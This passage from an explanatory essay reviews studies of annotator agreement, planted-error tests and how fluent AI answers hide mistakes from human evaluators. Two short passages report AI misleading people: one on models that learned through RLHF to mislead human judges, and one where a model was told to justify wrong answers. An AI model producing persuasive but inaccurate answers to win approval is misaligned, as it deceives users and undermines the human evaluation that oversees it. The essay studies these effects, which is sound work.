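*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of disagreement. Six physicians judged answers to 100 patients' questions. Each question had one answer from a doctor and two from AI models. Three physicians rated whether each answer was correct, was relevant and communicated risks, sometimes judging the answer as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time.

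The study uses Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one in three when there are three possible ratings. That makes it possible to work back to raw agreement, shown in the fourth column:

| Criterion | Kappa, whole answers | Kappa, sentences | Two physicians agree on a whole answer | One physician repeats a rating of a whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 83% | 97% |
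| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 81% | 86% |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 49% | 47% |

When judging risks, physicians agreed with one another about as often as they repeated their own verdicts, so there is no sign of lasting differences between them. They may have found the question hard, because it requires noticing what an answer leaves out. When judging correctness, they nearly always repeated their own verdicts but differed from a colleague 17% of the time, which suggests lasting differences in knowledge or standards.

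The repeat figures are rough because each physician judged only six answers twice. When judging sentences for correctness, physicians apparently agreed with one another more often (93%) than with themselves (86%). That can't be true in the long run, so it must come from the small sample or from differences between the repeated answers and the rest.

Judging single sentences raised agreement on correctness and lowered it on relevance. A physician can check one claim without the rest of the answer, but needs the surrounding sentences to judge whether a sentence is relevant. The 0.90 agreement on correctness is unsurprising because nearly all the content was correct. Two people who each marked 96.5% of sentences correct at random would agree 93% of the time. As with the rare rejections in PairPref, high overall agreement is weak evidence that the physicians would agree on which sentences were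 wrong.

Physicians also scored doctors' answers lower for correctness when they judged whole answers (0.78 out of 1) than when they judged individual sentences (0.99). These answers were shorter than the AI models' answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians took length as a sign of quality, which would be another halo effect. Judging six sentences took almost twice as long as judging a whole answer, but ratings based on three sentences correlated strongly with those based on six.

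### Agreement and expertise

Expertise changes what annotators look for. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compares 50 written justifications from experts with 50 from crowdworkers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times, while the crowdworkers were much more likely to mention conciseness and specificity. The crowdworkers' comments came from an earlier project, so differences in the answers may explain some of the gap.

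Experts don't always agree with one another, however. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts' overall preferences showed moderate agreement in technology, history and law, but only slight agreement in physics and chemistry. If disagreement were mainly a matter of taste, we would expect more of it in history than in physics and chemistry, which have clearer right answers. The paper explains that detailed errors are hard to find. If one chemist notices an error and another misses it, they may prefer different answers even with the same standards.

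Annotators agree more when they share a reference. In *LFQA-E* (2024), ten annotators with relevant training compared answers with a reference text and reached a kappa of about 0.65. Before starting, they had to reach 90% consistency on a practice set. They then extracted the key points from the reference and checked each answer for them. This makes personal taste matter much less, but every annotator will also repeat any mistake in the reference.

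Seeing an AI system's verdict may have a similar effect on people outside their speciality. In a small exercise in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where their judgment differed from a model's, and they deferred to the model more often when the question was further from their expertise. They may have learned something from its explanation, but annotators who all defer to the same model will agree with one another even when it is wrong.

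*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), the largest dataset on long answers, can't show how agreement varies with expertise. It combines 1.3 million pairwise preferences from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of expert and crowdworker judgments, and votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Its published agreement figures (0.65 and 0.55 on Gwet's AC1) measure agreement on whether a prompt counts as a long-form question, not on which answer is better.

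They did estimate which qualities predict people's choices, using automatic scores for about 5,000 pairs. Coherence had a weight of 0.59 and completeness 0.41, compared with 0.05 for factuality. Factuality's weight may be low because people missed errors, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiments, though the automatic tool may also have measured accuracy badly. Predictions from these scores matched people's choices 68% of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions matched 69%. Disagreement between people limits how high such figures can go. If 73% of people prefer A, a model that always predicts A will correctly predict 73% of their votes.

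### What more annotators can average out

Adding annotators cancels out errors that go in different directions. If each annotator picks the better answer 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five will pick it 94% of the time. This works for lapses in attention and temporary changes of mind, as long as annotators pick the better answer more often than not.

Other causes of disagreement remain however many people vote:

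| Cause | Result with many annotators | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Careless slips and passing changes of mind | The usual choice wins | More annotators |
| Lasting differences in taste | An accurate estimate of the split | Reporting the split |
| Different readings of the prompt or criterion | A result that depends on who holds which reading | Clearer prompts and separate questions |
| No preference | An even split, or a win for whatever people pick by default | An undecided option; repeat judgments |
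| An error that most people miss | A confident vote for the wrong answer | Fact-checking; annotators who know the subject |

If 60% of people prefer the long answer about necklaces and 40% prefer the short one, a larger sample will measure that split more precisely but won't make either group wrong. A majority label hides the minority's preference. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs where people's preferences diverged (74%) as on pairs where people agreed on a winner (73%), so replacing people with such a judge would also hide the split.

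Differences in how annotators interpret a criterion are harder to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each annotator may answer consistently, so repeat judgments would make this look like a lasting difference in taste. To find the cause, a researcher has to ask annotators how they understood the word.

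Adding annotators can make the majority label less accurate when each annotator is likely to miss an error. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of picking the correct answer, a majority of 25 will be right about 85% of the time. If a fluent but wrong answer lowers that chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 15% of the time. Distinguishing these two cases requires ground truth.

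## Tests with known errors

A researcher can create ground truth by planting an error in one of two answers, then see which answer annotators pick. Few such tests use human annotators, and researchers rarely publish how often those annotators agreed with one another. But the published results are enough to estimate how often people notice errors and calculate how much they would agree with one another if they missed most errors.

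### Planted errors in similar answers

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a dataset of this kind called LongFact pairwise. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 100 questions on specific subjects twice each, in about five sentences for most questions and eight for the rest. They then planted one to three errors by hand in one answer of each pair, changing details such as names, numbers and dates. They left the style alone as far as they could and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other answer. Three annotators without special expertise judged all 100 pairs and could call a tie.

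Ties made up 18% of the judgments. When annotators picked a winner, they chose the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time, so about 63% of all judgments were right and 19% were wrong.

In one pair, the question is about the architecture that inspired the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The less accurate answer gives the tower nine storeys instead of eight and suggests that sabotage may have helped to make it lean, within two smooth paragraphs about Romanesque arches and marble. A reader who doesn't know how many storeys the tower has can see that the answers differ, but then has to find out which is right. Even the more accurate answer gives a doubtful date for the last bell, 1377, although the tower's largest bell is from the 1650s. Findeis and colleagues say only that the answers without planted errors are likely to be more accurate.

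Both answers in a pair came from the same model and read much alike, so annotators had little reason to prefer the wrong one for its writing. People choosing between a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one would probably choose correctly less often.

Findeis and colleagues call the annotators' judgments preferences but don't publish the instructions, so it is also unclear what the annotators were trying to do. Annotators who knew that one answer contained errors, or who could search the web, would find more errors than annotators who only had to pick the better text.

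The instructions made a large difference on these pairs, at least for AI judges. GPT-4o picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time when the prompt just asked for the better one, but 78% when longer instructions told it to write its own answer first. With a tool that checked individual claims on the web, it scored about 80% with either prompt. People scored 72% if each tie counts as half right.

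Findeis and colleagues did not publish how often the three annotators agreed. If 63% of individual judgments were right, 19% wrong and 18% ties, two annotators could have agreed on anywhere from 30% to 100% of pairs. The percentages could instead describe one combined verdict per pair, with 63 of 82 decided pairs judged correctly. In that case, individual annotators were probably right less often, because combining three judgments removes some mistakes made by only one annotator.

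### From missed errors to agreement

One way to interpret these figures is to suppose that each annotator has a 63% chance of being right on any pair, a 19% chance of being wrong and an 18% chance of calling a tie. Suppose also that annotators who notice an error pick the other answer, and that those who don't either call a tie or pick at random. All the wrong choices are then random picks, and random picks are right half the time, so another 19% of judgments were right by luck. Annotators therefore noticed an error in 63 − 19 = 44% of cases.

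The estimate depends on how the annotators who missed the errors guessed. If they leaned towards the wrong answer by 60 to 40, about 50% of all annotators noticed the errors. If they leaned towards the right answer by the same margin, perhaps because of a vague memory, only about 35% did.

Two annotators who judge independently will give the same response on 0.63² + 0.19² + 0.18² = 46.5% of pairs. If the right answer is equally often on the left and on the right, kappa is 0.15. All the annotators in this model want the more accurate answer, but fewer than half of them can tell which one it is. A researcher who saw only the agreement rate and kappa might wrongly conclude that the annotators had different tastes.

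Some real errors are easier to spot than others, which raises agreement. In the extreme case, everyone notices the errors in 44% of pairs and nobody notices them in the other 56%. Each annotator's share of right answers stays the same, but two annotators now agree on 63% of pairs.

Hiring more annotators will help if each has the same chance of noticing every error, because a large enough group will then favour the right answer on every pair. If nobody notices the errors in 56% of pairs, more annotators will only add guesses on those pairs. The missing agreement figure would have helped to tell these cases apart.

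Now suppose that style favours the wrong answer and that annotators have to choose. Only 5% notice the error, and 90% of the rest pick the polished answer. So 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% choose wrongly and 14.5% choose rightly. The table compares this case with the LongFact figures, again for two annotators who judge independently:

| | Notice the error | Right | Wrong | Tied | Two annotators match | Kappa |
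|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar style, ties allowed | 44% | 63% | 19% | 18% | 46.5% | 0.15 |
| Similar style, forced choice | 44% | 72% | 28% | none | 60% | 0.19 |
| Polished wrong answer, forced choice | 5% | 14.5% | 85.5% | none | 75% | 0.50 |

The annotators in the bottom row agree the most and are nearly always wrong, so a project that chose its annotators or instructions by kappa would pick that row. Agreement can be high because nearly everyone misses the errors and makes the same mistake. When many people miss the errors and guess, agreement can be low.

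The 5% and the 90% are invented, but the same reasoning works for other values. If a share n of annotators notice the error and a share s of the rest pick the polished answer, then

share who choose rightly = n + (1 − n)(1 − s)

Most choices are right only if n is greater than (s − 0.5)/s. When s is 90%, more than 44.4% of annotators must notice the error. The LongFact estimate of 44% is just below that threshold, so annotators who notice errors at that rate could do no better than chance if the wrong answers were polished enough.

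The model also assumes that everyone who notices an error chooses the other answer. If some of them prefer the polished answer despite its error, even fewer choices will be correct.

AI judges have produced a result close to the bottom row. Findeis and colleagues also made 310 pairs of computer programs, each with an existing correct solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. AI judges that only read the code picked the correct program 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the judges prefer text that resembles their own. Judges that could run the code did much better, picking the correct program about 71% of the time in two of the comparisons. No human annotators judged these pairs, so it isn't known whether the same style would have misled people.

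It is possible for people to detect as few as 5% of errors. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers reported errors in assertively worded answers less than a tenth as often as experts did.

### Checking answers against a document

People should notice more errors when they can see the evidence. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested this with 162 Americans. Participants read AI-generated answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found, and marked each answer as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had an AI model write the false answers and matched them to the true ones in format and detail, so that participants could tell them apart only by their content.

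One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. A third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer and had no access to the article.

Irons and colleagues give exact figures for how many judgments were correct and how many answers people accepted. Together with the 30% error rate, these are enough to work out how many wrong answers each group caught:

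| What people could consult | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | All judgments correct | Expected match between two people | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 91% | 86% | 77% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 84% | 83% | 72% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 40% | 98% | 81% | 83% | 25 seconds |

The share of correct judgments did not differ reliably between the groups. Most answers were right, so people who accepted nearly all of them still judged most correctly. But the group with AI explanations accepted 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for the group with the article. People were equally confident in all three groups.

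The expected match in the table is calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes that people judge independently and that all wrong answers are equally hard to judge, as are all right ones. Under these assumptions, agreement is highest in the group that catches the fewest errors, because its members accept almost every answer, and lowest in the group that catches the most.

It is less clear that the explanations misled people. No group judged the answers without any help, so part of the gap may come from not having the article. The researchers also told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. People who thought they were reading an honest check had good reason to rely on it.

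Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a study's location. On lists and summaries, which can include a false claim among several plausible ones, the group with AI explanations was less accurate than the group with the article. In one false summary, feeding predators had raised a bird's breeding success by 35%. In the true one, it had cut the share of nests lost to predators from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. Both sound like research findings, so readers can only tell which is right by checking the source.

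Participants also rated their trust, and higher trust was associated with more missed errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the AI that wrote the answers averaged 5.4 with explanations and 4.1 with the article, although people trusted the explanations no more than the article. Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. Irons and colleagues note that the influence may go either way, since people who accept most answers may conclude that the AI is reliable.

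These detection rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The researchers replaced participants who hardly opened the supporting material, whereas people in the citation experiment by Ding and colleagues looked at the sources of only about one answer in ten. Participants here also knew their job was to find mistakes. Even so, those who had the whole article missed about a quarter of the wrong answers.

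### Answers that miss what the user meant

An answer can be wrong for a particular user even if every statement in it is true. If someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the right answer is Edmund Gwenn for the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough for the 1994 remake. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) developed a method for deciding when an AI assistant should ask what the user means. To check their automatic scoring, they recruited nine people at their university.

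In one task, people compared final answers from two AI systems after reading what the user had meant. They marked 39 of 96 pairs (41%) as equally good. In the other 57, their choice matched an automatic correctness score 41 times (72%). With so few choices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%.

The 72% measures something different from the 77% for LongFact, because nobody planted errors in these answers. Another AI model scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer, and gave extra credit for relevant detail. When a person's judgment differed from the score, either could have been wrong. Many of the ties may also be accurate, because both systems often answer easy questions correctly.

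Another part of the study has clearer evidence of missed errors. People read a conversation, took the role of the user and said whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. The researchers compared these judgments with those of a simulated user, an AI model that was given the question's intended meaning. Among the cases in which the simulated user was stricter, they found six answers that seemed satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. People had accepted these answers even though they could also see that meaning.

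Eight people judged the same ten conversations in this task. In the published votes, they were unanimous on six conversations and split 6–2, 5–3, 5–3 and 4–4 on the others, so two randomly chosen people agreed 79% of the time. On one of the unanimous conversations, their verdict was the opposite of the simulated user's, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't say who was right.

### Earlier evidence on convincing errors

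Three older studies found similar problems with now-outdated models. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check claims using either search results or ChatGPT's explanations. People with explanations were faster than those with search results and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explanations that argued both sides reduced this problem but didn't make people more accurate than search results did. Three years later, Irons and colleagues found much the same trade-off between speed and missed errors.

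Samia Kabir and colleagues, in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), studied ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found that 52% contained incorrect information. In a small experiment, programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers. They preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, often because its answers were thorough and well written, and they overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. Programmers who made the effort could check these errors more easily than most historical facts, because code can be tested.

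*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, suggests that training on human judgments can make errors harder to spot. The researchers had people with limited time judge answers from models before and after such training. People approved wrong answers more often when they came from the models after training, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. Training had made the models more convincing but not more accurate at the tasks. In the model above, training lowered n, the share of people who notice an error. Annotators who judge answers from one generation of models well may therefore do worse on answers from the next.

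### Lawyers and an intended order of quality

Some recent results are more favourable to pairwise judgments. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged AI-written legal work, such as summaries of court orders and advice on contracts. For each of 30 tasks, an Anthropic model wrote answers at three levels, following instructions that called for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. The lawyers compared answers in pairs, without a tie option, or scored them one at a time against a rubric, a detailed list of criteria.

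| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average correlation between the combined ranking and the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A single choice by the lawyers was right only two times in three, despite the high correlation of 0.908. Russell Yang explains the difference in a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026). Even if annotators were right only 51% of the time, enough independent votes would produce a perfect ranking.

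Here each pair of quality levels received about 17 votes per task. If each vote is independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. The combined ranking is good evidence that the lawyers as a group tended to prefer the better work on most tasks, but weak evidence that any one lawyer could reliably tell better work from worse.

A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices 66.2% of the time, but two lawyers rarely saw the same pair of texts because the model wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level. The 66.2% therefore measures agreement that, for example, excellent work is better than good work on a given task. It doesn't measure how often two lawyers would pick the same text from the same pair.

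Length explains much of the lawyers' success. Better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance is associated with length. If so, the share of choices that match the intended order would fall from 66.9% to about 56% without the effect of length. They caution that length may be part of quality in legal work, because a thorough answer has to cover more exceptions. That is reasonable, but a long answer with a mistake could have won for the same reason.

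The study contains no planted errors. The weaker answers were shallower or less complete, which a lawyer can see by comparing two answers. The researchers did not record whether any of the weaker answers misstated the law. The results show that experts can recognise more thorough work, but not that they would notice one wrong deadline in an otherwise excellent memo.

The poor result for rubrics may also reflect these particular rubrics more than scoring in general. When answers from two levels were compared on a single criterion, both received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. *SoK* (2026), a review of ways to grade legal answers, treats JudgmentBench as a strong case for pairwise comparison when the aim is to rank answers. But it notes that a preference alone provides neither reasons nor a grade that would still hold if the other answers changed.

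### Rankings that match accuracy

*Correct Looks Better* (2026) found that rankings from pairwise comparisons can come close to rankings by accuracy. Remeli and Hardt ranked 10 to 27 AI models on each of five sets of test questions with known answers, on subjects such as school mathematics and graduate-level science. The judge saw two answers to the same question, without the answer key, and chose the one it was more confident was correct, which is closer to a trust judgment than a preference judgment.

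All the judges were AI models. With a small OpenAI model as the judge, only 6% to 9% of pairs of models were in the wrong order on four of the five tests. The fifth test, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions, only 4.9% of which the judge could answer correctly itself. On that test, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order, and this rose to 38% when the same judge instead marked each answer as right or wrong.

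A ranking can be accurate even if many of the judgments behind it are wrong. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and another 50%, independently of each other. Only the better model is right on 30% of questions, only the weaker one is right on 20%, and both are right or both are wrong on the remaining 50%. If the judge picks the right answer 60% of the time when only one is right, and chooses at random otherwise, the better model wins 51% of comparisons. With tens of thousands of comparisons, that is enough to rank it first.

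This works only if the judge's mistakes don't favour the weaker model. If the weaker model writes more attractively and wins 55% of the comparisons where both answers are right or both are wrong, the better model wins only 48.5% of all comparisons and ranks second, however many votes there are. In Remeli and Hardt's data, almost 58% of comparisons were of this kind, so style could have affected many of the results. Yet correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for related models changed the rankings very little.

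One reason is that, among these models, poor presentation often went with poor accuracy, so even a judge that reacted to presentation often favoured the more accurate model. Weaker models tended to repeat themselves after giving their final answer, and judges penalised this. When the researchers added such repetition to one answer, the chance that the judge picked it fell from 65% to 29%. The effect almost disappeared when only one of the two answers was correct.

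That connection might not hold for models trained to win comparisons, which Remeli and Hardt did not test. The errors also differed from those in LongFact. Each question had a definite answer, so a wrong reply failed at the one thing the user had asked for, and on a mathematics problem the judge could redo the working. In a long answer with a single wrong date, the error is a small part of the text, so a judge could miss it or still like the rest.
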